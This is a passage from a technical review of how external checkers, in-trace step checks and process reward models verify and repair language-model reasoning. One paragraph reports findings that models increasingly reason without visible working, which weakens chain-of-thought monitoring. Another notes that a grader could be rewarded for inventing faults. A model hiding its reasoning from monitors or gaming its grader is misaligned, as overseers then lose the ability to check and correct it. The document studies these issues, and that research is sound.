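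Builders may not have to write all the critics by hand. GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of the TravelPlanner critics after researchers told it what each one should check and where to find the data. Its code needed only small fixes, such as to the syntax of function calls. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that a model could list the kinds of critics needed with light human supervision, but they don't say how many it missed.

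A missing critic is easy to overlook. In the meeting task, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic that Gundawar and colleagues describe checks only whether each planned meeting can take place, so a feasible plan to meet just one friend would pass. *Trip+* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro handled dates, hotels and budgets reliably, but 99% of its valid travel plans had problems with pace, such as crowded schedules or too little rest.

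### How much the feedback should say

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared different kinds of feedback. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type, with up to 15 rounds per problem. External programs checked the answers because GPT-4 judged its own poorly. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. The last column shows the results when the model received only the original prompt, up to 15 times, and never saw its earlier attempts.

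| Problem | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

Detailed feedback clearly helped only in Blocksworld. Elsewhere, naming the error changed the result by at most a few problems in 100, and fresh attempts without feedback often did about as well as attempts with it. Much of the gain therefore came from letting the model guess repeatedly and having a program recognise a correct answer. The error messages in Mystery Blocksworld were as specific as those in Blocksworld, but GPT-4 probably couldn't work out how to act on them.

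Gundawar and colleagues found that specific feedback helped more clearly on calendar problems. GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when told only that a time didn't work than when the feedback named a conflict. Listing every conflict worked about as well as naming only the first. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), by contrast, telling the same model only whether its answer passed or failed produced 75% of the total gain on a graph-drawing task.

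Feedback may help most when it lists the valid options. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two small models on 50 text-based games with at most four calls. Telling the model where the failure was and what value caused it helped little more than the raw error message. Also listing the permitted alternatives raised success by 42 and 44 percentage points over the raw message. In the Lisbon example, the feedback could include the hotel budget if the boat tour stays, €83 a night, and a list of hotels at that price. The checker must then do part of the planning, which is easy for hotel prices but in a puzzle may be as hard as the original problem.

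Specific messages can take little work to write. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), a model finds every point where a checking program can reject a layout and writes an explanation for each.

### How repair loops stall

A repair can fix one violation and cause another. A cheaper hotel may bring the Lisbon plan within budget but be too far from the museum for a morning visit. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, point out that changing the accommodation can affect both transport and cost. After ten rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's plans satisfied 89% of the commonsense constraints and 62% of the explicit ones, but only 21% of the plans satisfied every constraint. Checking each item separately isn't enough. *Dittany* (2026) notes that a valid hotel and a valid train can together exceed the budget.

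*SBCO* (2026) reruns all its checks after each repair. It keeps the new plan only if fewer checks fail and none that previously passed now fails. Otherwise, it restores the old plan. This prevents a repair from making the checked results worse, but it can reject a repair that needs one more change to work. If switching to the cheaper hotel makes the museum visit too early, SBCO undoes the switch, even though keeping it and moving the visit to the afternoon would have solved both problems.

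The model may also return to a plan that the critics have already rejected. In Gundawar and colleagues' basic setup, each prompt contained only the latest rejected plan, and the temperature was 0, so the model gave nearly the same reply whenever it saw the same prompt. If the repair of plan A gives plan B and the repair of B gives A, the loop can alternate between them until the budget runs out. Including more rejected plans in the prompt improved accuracy on calendar problems, but including more than ten helped little further.

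A more direct fix is to remove options that can't work. If a room has a seven-night minimum and the traveller is staying five, the scaffold can delete that room from the data in the next prompt. On TravelPlanner, this raised GPT-4o's score from 21% to 36%, but GPT-4o-mini improved by less than one point. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to use feedback fully, and that varied sampling helps only modestly. The study ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data, but did not find the cause.

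A faulty critic can send a correct answer back for repair. *ORSMT* (2026) describes an optimisation problem with a certified answer of 34. A verifier called Opt-Verifier rejected that answer in favour of an alternative whose listed costs actually added up to 37. A scaffold that reruns the arithmetic in code before passing on the feedback would catch this error.

Some problems have so few valid answers that the generator rarely gets close to one. For trips to ten cities, GPT-4o-mini solved none of 200 problems with or without the loop, and GPT-4o solved none without it and six with it. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) likewise found that error reports occasionally help a model fix an answer that is nearly right but don't reliably enable it to plan.

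In such cases, a search program can take over the repair. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that starts from a draft and removes its flaws. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps from GPT-4's draft, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's draft, slightly more than from an empty plan.

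## Checking steps while the model is still reasoning

A repair loop starts only after the model has finished its trace, so the model keeps writing after its first mistake. Suppose a 10,000-token trace goes wrong after 2,000 tokens. With an answer check, the model writes another 8,000 tokens before the check runs, and a fresh attempt takes about 10,000 more. If a process check catches the faulty line immediately, the model has only the remaining 8,000 tokens to write.

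SymStep and LogicTrack check steps during reasoning but require the model to write each step in a fixed format. Two other systems from 2026 read ordinary reasoning traces.

### How far an early error spreads

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often one bad step leads to a wrong answer. They took traces in which the small open model Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 33.5% of cases when the altered step came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three quarters. Part of the difference comes from the number of steps left. The error rate was 19.7% when one or two remained and 41.0% when nine or more did.

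The difficulty of the problem mattered much more than the position of the change. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems, where the model mostly ignored the altered line, but in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems.

*FoE* (2026) describes the spread of errors as a forest. A root error stays in the text and later steps reuse it. Fixing one of those later steps usually doesn't stop new errors, but correcting the root prevents most of them. In the Lisbon example, telling the model to drop the boat tour would leave the €240 hotel bill in place, and the model could then spend the imaginary savings on something else.

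In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), models whose first step pointed to a wrong answer usually finished with a wrong answer too. That doesn't prove the first step caused the failure, because a hard problem makes both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong.

Reasoning models often recover from disruptions to their reasoning without help. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the traces of nine open reasoning models with wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and other changes. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, though less reliably when the disruption came early. However, they were tested only on problems that all nine had already solved, so the results may not carry over to problems near the limit of a model's ability. Irrelevant or misleading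 text could also make a trace more than three times as long, so an early check can reduce computation even when the model would eventually have corrected itself.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help models recover. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the traces, most of these expressions disappeared and accuracy fell. Both systems below begin many of their corrections with "Wait".

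### Testing equations as they appear

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check the equations in a model's working without using a second model:

1. As text arrives, a program searches it for newly completed equations. It splits a chain such as *a* = *b* = *c* into *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*.
2. It skips definitions, trivial statements and equations whose two sides contain different symbols. The last rule excludes many equations that the model is trying to solve, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, which is not meant to hold for every *x*.
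3. SymPy, a computer algebra program, replaces the symbols with sample numbers and compares the two sides.
4. If they disagree, the scaffold deletes whatever the model has written since that line, adds a short correction and lets the model continue.

Suppose the model writes (*x* + 3)² = *x*² + 9. Both sides equal 9 at *x* = 0, but at *x* = 1 they equal 16 and 10, so the check fails. The correction lists the two values and marks the line as wrong, but doesn't give the correct expansion. The faulty line stays in the trace so the correction can refer to it, whereas LogicTrack deletes a failed step.

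Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on a CPU, while the model keeps generating on a GPU. If SymPy can't evaluate an equation or runs out of time, the scaffold doesn't interrupt the model. The scaffold makes at most three corrections per question.

The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics. Each model attempted every problem five times with the checks and five times without.

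| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

For the last column, Elimelech and colleagues also ran the checker over the finished answers from the runs without corrections, so that they could compare flagged answers in both conditions. Accuracy hardly changed among answers with no flagged line, so the overall gain is roughly the share of flagged answers times the gain among them. For Qwen3-30B this gives 0.53 × 10.2, or about 5.4 points, close to the measured 5.6.

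The checks increased token use by 6% to 7%. Nearly all of the extra tokens were reasoning the model wrote after a correction, since the scaffold discarded an average of only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer.

The checks helped most on problems that a model solved only some of the time. The researchers grouped problems by the number of correct answers in four of the unchecked runs and compared accuracy on the remaining run. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose by 8.4 to 8.8 points on problems with one to three correct answers out of four, and these problems produced about 82% of the total gain. With the checks, the model solved 958 problems in all five runs, up from 796. Generating several answers and taking a vote might help on the same problems, though even three answers would triple the token use. The study didn't test this, as it compares the method only with uninterrupted generation.

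The checker also flags many correct answers. It flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers, although the model got only 37.6% wrong. Across the three models, it found a violation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers. Even if the 72% figure is for Qwen3-30B, at least 40% of its correct answers must have contained a flagged line.

Some of those lines were probably real errors that the model later corrected, but others may have been false rejections. If a problem states that *x* is positive, the line √(*x*²) = *x* is correct, but a checker that tries *x* = −2 will reject it. An equation to be solved that has *x* on both sides, such as *x*² = 2*x* + 3, would also pass the filters and fail the test.

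### Asking a copy of the model where it stands

A program can recognise an equation by its form, but it can't easily extract a position in a maze or a half-finished seating plan from prose. *interwhen*, whose rule checkers blocked the wrong refund described earlier, gets this information from the model itself.

On puzzles and programming tasks, after every 40 blank lines in the trace, the scaffold starts a second run of the same model, which Bhat and colleagues call a fork. The fork continues from the text so far, and the scaffold prompts it to list the current state. In a maze, the state includes the position, the latest move and the number of turns so far. The original run keeps going without a pause.

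A checker compares the reported state with the rules. If it finds a violation, the scaffold stops the original run, deletes the text generated since the fork, adds the checker's message and resumes the run. Otherwise, the original run continues without interruption. After more than five corrections, the system returns "No solution".

A reasoning trace also contains guesses that the model may soon abandon, so for logic puzzles the prompt asks only for the assignments the model is sure of. In about 12,000 states from maze traces, the fork gave a wrong value 5 times and no value 15 times.

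Forks use more computation than equation checks. A fork needs about 20 tokens to state an arithmetic expression, but up to 800 to list the spatial relationships on a map. Bhat and colleagues argue that running the checks in parallel adds almost no delay when nothing is wrong, but their experiments shared servers, so they didn't measure running times. Elimelech and colleagues point out that such checks compete with the generator for GPU capacity.

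A successful check can also shorten the reasoning. In the Game of 24, the scaffold ends the reasoning as soon as a fork returns a correct expression. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking from 95.0% to 97.2% and cut its token use by 38%.

### Process checks compared with answer checks

Bhat and colleagues also applied the same checkers only to finished answers, to find out whether checking during reasoning adds anything. In both versions, the model could start again if its final answer failed, with at most four attempts in total. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, with token use relative to a single run without checks.

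| Task | Accuracy with answer checks | Tokens | Accuracy with process checks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.8% | 100% | 97.9% | 133% |
| SpatialMap | 74.8% | 100% | 85.3% | 154% |
| VERINA-CODE | 64.0% | 216% | 76.5% | 226% |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 97.4% | 145% | 99.5% | 117% |
| Game of 24 | 99.5% | 106% | 99.5% | 69% |

Maze has multiple-choice questions about a path, such as how many right turns it contains, and SpatialMap has questions about where places lie in relation to one another. On both tasks, the answer check rarely rejected anything, so the version with answer checks used about as many tokens as a single run and had identical results with two attempts and with four. One likely reason is that the final answer is only a letter, which contains none of the moves or spatial claims that the checkers test. The gains of 9 and 11 points therefore come mainly from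 checking more of the work rather than checking it sooner.

The Maze checker also has the full map, so a short program with the same information could answer the questions directly. Some of the checker's messages nearly reveal the answer. For example, when the question is whether the exit lies in a certain direction, the checker can tell the model that its "yes" or "no" is incorrect. This may help explain why the first correction in a maze trace raised the model's probability of choosing the right option from 0.40 to 0.88. On SpatialMap, corrections raised it by only about 8 points on average.

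In VERINA-CODE, the model writes programs in Lean and the checker tries to compile them. This is a better test of process checks because a finished program contains everything the compiler needs, and the answer check did trigger retries. Process checks still scored 12.5 points higher than the answer check with almost the same number of tokens. But they allowed up to five corrections within each of the four attempts, so the model had more chances to learn from compiler errors. The experiment doesn't separate that advantage from the benefit of finding errors early.

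The benefit of checking during reasoning is clearer on ZebraLogic and Game of 24, where process checks used fewer tokens than answer checks with retries and reached almost the same accuracy.

The generator must also be able to use the corrections. On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, a single run with process checks raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 69.8% to 90.6%, but raised the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B only from 23.4% to 29.2%.

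### When false alarms make steering harmful

Bhat and colleagues use a simple probability model, a two-state Markov chain, to work out when interruptions help. At each step, the trace either follows all the rules or breaks at least one. A correct trace has a fixed chance of breaking a rule at the next step, and a faulty trace has a fixed chance of recovering, so the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

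Over a long run, the share of steps on which the trace is correct is

recovery chance / (recovery chance + slip chance).

Checks change both numbers. A true alarm can make recovery more likely, but a false alarm interrupts correct work and may cause a slip. Steering does harm in the long run if

recovery chance with checks / slip chance with checks < recovery chance without checks / slip chance without checks.

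For example, suppose a model slips 5% of the time and recovers 20% of the time on its own. Its trace is then correct on 80% of steps. If a checker catches half of all violations and its messages fix 60% of those, the chance of recovery doubles to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. But suppose the model stays correct only half the time after a false alarm. Whether the checker helps overall then depends on how often it interrupts a correct trace.

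| False alarms on correct steps | Slip chance | Correct steps in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 5% | 80% |
| 0% | 5% | 89% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 81% |
| 20% | 14% | 74% |

Steering breaks even at a false alarm rate of about 11%, even though this checker doubles the rate of recovery. Short tasks tolerate fewer false alarms, because there is little to repair early on in a trace that starts out correct. With a 10% false alarm rate, steering makes the trace less likely to be correct at each of the first eleven steps and only slightly more likely after that.

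If the checker never raises a false alarm, steering can't do harm in this model as long as the generator fixes errors at least as often after a steering message as it would on its own. Steering also can't lower the long-run share for a generator that never recovers on its own, because that share is already zero. Where false alarms are common, Bhat and colleagues suggest using milder messages, asking the generator to consider a change only if appropriate. But the generator may also be more likely to ignore a milder message when the alarm is real.

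The probability estimates come from logs for two rules in the telecom test. The checkers raised no false alarms, and every correction worked, so the harmful case never arose. The analysis also assumes that every step carries the same risk, which isn't true of tasks such as Checkers Jumping.

### Errors that never appear in the trace

Checking an equation on its own doesn't show whether it belongs in the solution. In the Lisbon example, the line 120 × 2 = 240 is true, so the equation checker would pass it even though the trip lasts three nights. It would also pass a solution that answers the wrong question or uses a method that can't work, as long as every equation is true. Catching the hotel error takes a rule like those in *interwhen*, one that compares the number of nights with the booking dates. Similarly, a program that compiles can still compute the wrong thing.

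Process checks also depend on the model writing down the reasoning that produces its answer. On the grade-school problems, Jia and Mu's model usually reached the right answer despite the altered line, so a checker that flagged the line would usually have interrupted a run that was going to succeed. A trace without visible errors may also have had little to do with the answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across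 the model lifecycle?* that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down.

The scaffold must also be able to read the trace, cut it and continue from the edited version. Both teams tested their trace checks on open models. For commercial models, Bhat and colleagues checked the agent's tool calls instead, which the scaffold can read even when the reasoning is hidden. With the full set of checks, telecom scores in solo mode rose from 47.1% to 84.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 71.5% to 94.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. The gain was smaller on VitaBench's travel-booking tasks, where the larger GPT-5.4 went from 55.0% to 57.7%.

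## Training a model to grade each step

A process reward model can learn to flag the hotel error in the Lisbon plan without a rule about nights. It is a language model that developers train on labelled solutions. It reads the problem and the solution so far, then scores the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. An outcome reward model, such as the ranker that Cobbe and colleagues trained, gives the whole solution a single score. Both are called reward models because reinforcement learning uses such scores as training rewards, but developers also use the scores to choose among finished solutions.

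### What a labelled step looks like

In one example from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model must find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°.

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| Cosine repeats every 360° | Correct |
| 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Correct |
| cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°) | First error |
| cos(−28°) = cos 28° | No label |

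The third step relies on a false identity, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The fourth step is true on its own but continues from a wrong value, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct. Annotators usually avoid the problem by marking only the first error.

During training, the model outputs a score *r* for each labelled step. The label *y* is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training reduces

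loss = −Σ [*y* ln *r* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *r*)].

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. Outcome reward models use the same formula with one label per solution.

### Turning step scores into a choice

The scaffold has to combine each solution's step scores into one number to rank the solutions. Suppose a process reward model grades three Lisbon plans of five steps each, and plan C has the wrong hotel bill in its second step.

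| Plan | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.70, 0.99, 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.98, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

Each rule ranks a different plan highest. Plan B has the highest product. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole plan is correct. The product also favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.95 give 0.77 and ten give 0.60. Plan A has the highest minimum score. Plan C has the highest last score, so using that score alone misses the hotel error. The last-score rule makes sense only if the final score reflects all the earlier steps, which depends on how the developers made the labels.

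The scores can also guide a search before any solution is complete. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps for each partial solution. The scaffold keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions and repeats the process. If the grader underrates a correct but unusual step, the search may drop the only path that leads to the answer.

### Why two early comparisons disagreed

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model on grade-school math problems. A generator with 70 billion parameters wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the scaffold chose an answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome reward model and 14.1% with the process reward model. Among solutions with the right answer, 4.4% contained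 a wrong step with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model, a difference well within the disagreement between human raters. In early tests, choosing the best candidate after every step, instead of ranking whole solutions, raised the error rate by one or two percentage points.

The outcome reward model had in effect learned to grade steps. Its scores after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer. They started the process reward model from the outcome reward model's weights and trained it on only 9,856 step labels, so the two graders were similar.

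The type of supervision made a larger difference to the generator's own reasoning. One generator learned only from whether its answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. With majority voting, they had similar shares of wrong answers (23.5% and 22.3%), but 19.8% of the first generator's solutions with correct answers contained wrong steps, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution included the claim that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total of 12 masks in two days.

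In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. People labelled each step positive, neutral or negative, where neutral covered steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions selected in this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

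The process reward model then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices were right. Taking the minimum instead of the product made little difference, giving 77.6%. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

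The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained several graders on the same solutions, changing only the type of label. The graders trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size.

The amount of step supervision probably explains much of the disagreement with Uesato's team, which had about one-eightieth as many step labels. In the controlled experiment, training on a few step labels led to similar performance to training on many answer labels, which fits the 2022 result. Problem difficulty also matters. ProcessBench's expert annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 18.8% of those to MATH problems. On the easier set, a right answer almost guarantees correct steps,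 so step labels add little. On harder problems, an outcome reward model also has to infer where a long solution went wrong.

### Labelling steps by rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generate them automatically:

1. Take a solution to a problem with a known answer and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a model finish the solution several times. Each continuation is a rollout.
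3. Count how many rollouts reach the known answer.

A hard label marks the step correct if at least one rollout succeeds. A soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

Both labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong but the model repairs the mistake in 10% of rollouts. The hard label will mark the step correct with probability 1 − 0.9^*N*, where *N* is the number of rollouts. That is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. A correct step in a very hard problem may also lead to the answer only 10% of the time, and then eight rollouts mark it wrong 43% of the time. Adding rollouts makes it less likely that a correct step is marked wrong, but more likely that a wrong step is marked correct. If a wrong step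 and a correct one have the same chance of leading to the answer, the labels can't distinguish them, however many rollouts are used.

Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human labels on 160 steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts but less accurate with more, apparently because of such repairs. A process reward model trained on rollout labels still scored 47.0% on MATH when choosing among 256 solutions from DeepSeek-67B, compared with 45.4% for majority voting and 45.3% for an outcome reward model. Combining its scores with voting gave 48.1%. The process reward model also did better than a grader trained on PRM800K. The researchers attributed this to having four times as much data, drawn from models similar to the ones it graded.

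### Ranking answers and finding errors

A grader can rank solutions well without being good at finding wrong steps. ProcessBench measures how well it finds them. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level, and the grader must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on fully correct solutions. A grader that accepts every solution has an F1 of zero because it misses every error.

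In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained graders on three kinds of labels and measured both abilities. To test ranking, they had each grader choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks.

| Source of the labels | Training solutions | Accuracy of chosen answers | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
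| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The graders' order reverses between the last two columns. The ranking test counts only final answers, so approving a faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer doesn't lower a grader's score. A stricter grader may reject that solution and choose one with a wrong answer. This matters most on hard problems. In ProcessBench's hardest set, 51.8% of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, though all the set's solutions came from open models available in 2024. On the ranking test, none of the three graders beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

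Some process reward models behave much like outcome reward models. In four published models that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. This may not matter to someone who needs only the answer, but it makes such models a poor choice for stopping a trace at its first mistake.

The best way to combine the step scores also depends on the source of the labels. A grader trained on rollouts estimates the chance of eventual success, so its last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same risks repeatedly. In tests, the last score worked better for graders trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum worked better for graders trained on labels from the other two sources.

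To clean up the rollout labels, the researchers kept only solutions where rollouts and a language model agreed on the error's location. About 40% of the data remained, and a grader trained on it matched one trained on the full set with the language model's labels. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on a larger dataset filtered the same way. It reached an F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. In the ranking test, the larger version scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points above an outcome reward model of the same size. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM improved error detection much more than answer selection.

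Progress since then has been uneven. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared graders on ProcessBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall score. The paper's own method beat it on the MATH part, but a grader trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations did very badly.

Formal tools can also label steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FOVER, which does this with the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle. This avoids confusing a correct step with a wrong but repairable one, but a person or program must first translate the step into formulas.

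### Graders that write before they score

The process reward models described so far output a score directly. A generative process reward model first writes a critique of the step and then a verdict, such as "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". The scaffold can sample several critiques of the same step and average their scores, so a builder can use more computation for checking without training a larger grader.

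In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built ThinkPRM from open reasoning models. Without further training, these models judged solutions unreliably, and some got stuck in loops or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. The researchers had a model write critiques of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 that were short enough, followed the format and matched the human label on every step. These critiques covered about 8,000 step labels, and training on them fixed most of the problems. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM beat graders that output only a number by up to 8 points, although those graders had trained on all 712,000 step labels.

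The filter compares only the verdicts with the human labels, so a critique can pass with the right verdict but a bad reason. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some such critiques may remain. Judging a solution by its final answer has the same weakness.

Written critiques may also help a grader grade unfamiliar material. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that most reward models, especially those that output only a number, can lose much of their accuracy when the subject, difficulty or even format of the reasoning changes. ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it beat number-only graders by 8% on graduate-level science questions and 4.5% on programming problems.

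*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds code to the critique. For each step, the grader writes an analysis and a short Python program, reads the output and then gives its verdict. In the Lisbon example, the program could compare the 2 in the hotel bill with the dates in the request.

GenPRM also labels steps from rollouts in a different way. It divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and marks the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If a step cuts the success rate from 60% to 30%, the ratio is 0.5 and the step is labeled wrong, although a hard label would almost certainly accept it. In a difficult problem, a step that changes the rate from 10% to 9% passes. Ratio labels raised the F1 to 75.2, from 73.2 with hard labels. A stricter threshold of 1.0 lowered it to 72.3, perhaps because chance can easily make a correct step appear to reduce the success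 rate.

The next table shows how much each part of the critique contributes for the 7-billion-parameter version, with eight critiques per step. The first row is a separate model trained on the same data without critiques.

| What the grader writes before its verdict | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, with its output | 66.5 |
| Analysis | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code, without running the code | 79.9 |
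| Analysis and code, with its output | 80.5 |

Most of the gain came from the written analysis, and running the code added less than a point. Competition mathematics may understate the value of code, since many errors in it are in the argument rather than the arithmetic.

Critiques also use tokens. On one set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that using those tokens to generate more solutions and take a majority vote worked better at small token budgets. GenPRM did better only at larger budgets.

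Many proofs have no final answer to compare with a known result. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a language model to grade whole proofs and point out their faults. If training rewarded only the grade, the grader could be rewarded for correctly giving a bad proof a low grade, even if it invented the fault. A model revising the proof to fix that fault would waste effort or damage a sound part of the proof. The system adds meta-verification, a second check on whether the criticisms are justified, which greatly reduced the number of invented faults.

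The proof generator learns to find and fix problems in its proofs before submitting them. As it improves, its proofs become harder to grade, so the developers spend more computation on checking them and use the results as new training labels for the grader. This removes the need for human labels at that stage, but if the checks repeatedly miss a mistake, the resulting wrong labels can end up in the next grader's training data.

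### Traces that backtrack

Most of this evidence comes from short, linear solutions. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps and come from ordinary models, not reasoning models. Reasoning models backtrack, so a wrong step doesn't necessarily make the solution wrong. ReasoningFlow found that most of their erroneous steps have no connection to the final answer.

The usual ways of combining step scores work less well when a model makes a wrong guess and then corrects it. Suppose a model guesses that *x* = 3, tests the guess, rejects it and then correctly finds *x* = 5. A grader would be right to give the false guess 0.1 and every other step 0.95. But the minimum for the whole trace is then 0.1, and the product is even lower, so the scaffold may choose a trace in which the model never tested its first guess. Labels that stop at the first error have a similar problem, because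 they leave out the correction.

The better a model is at recovering from mistakes, the less its rollouts reveal about whether a given step is correct. *Athena* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, tried using a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to finish the solutions. The model repaired earlier mistakes so often that rollouts marked more than 98% of steps correct, so a grader could match those labels 98% of the time by approving every step. The experiment was preliminary, but the way rollouts work predicts the same result, because a model that can recover from a wrong step may still reach the right answer.

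One alternative is to judge a long trace at two levels. Liu and colleagues describe ReasonFlux, which scores individual steps for quality and coherence and scores the overall strategy separately. A grader could then accept an abandoned guess as a reasonable part of a sound strategy. But Athena's developers say more research is needed on whether checking intermediate steps makes sense for reasoning models at all. For now, a high ProcessBench score is weak evidence that a grader will work on these models' traces.

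### When the check becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes solutions, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way, with a reward after every step. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the reward came from an outcome reward model. Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of reward. After reviewing later work, Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are better for ranking solutions but not for reinforcement learning. They suggest that too little training data makes the step scores noisy.

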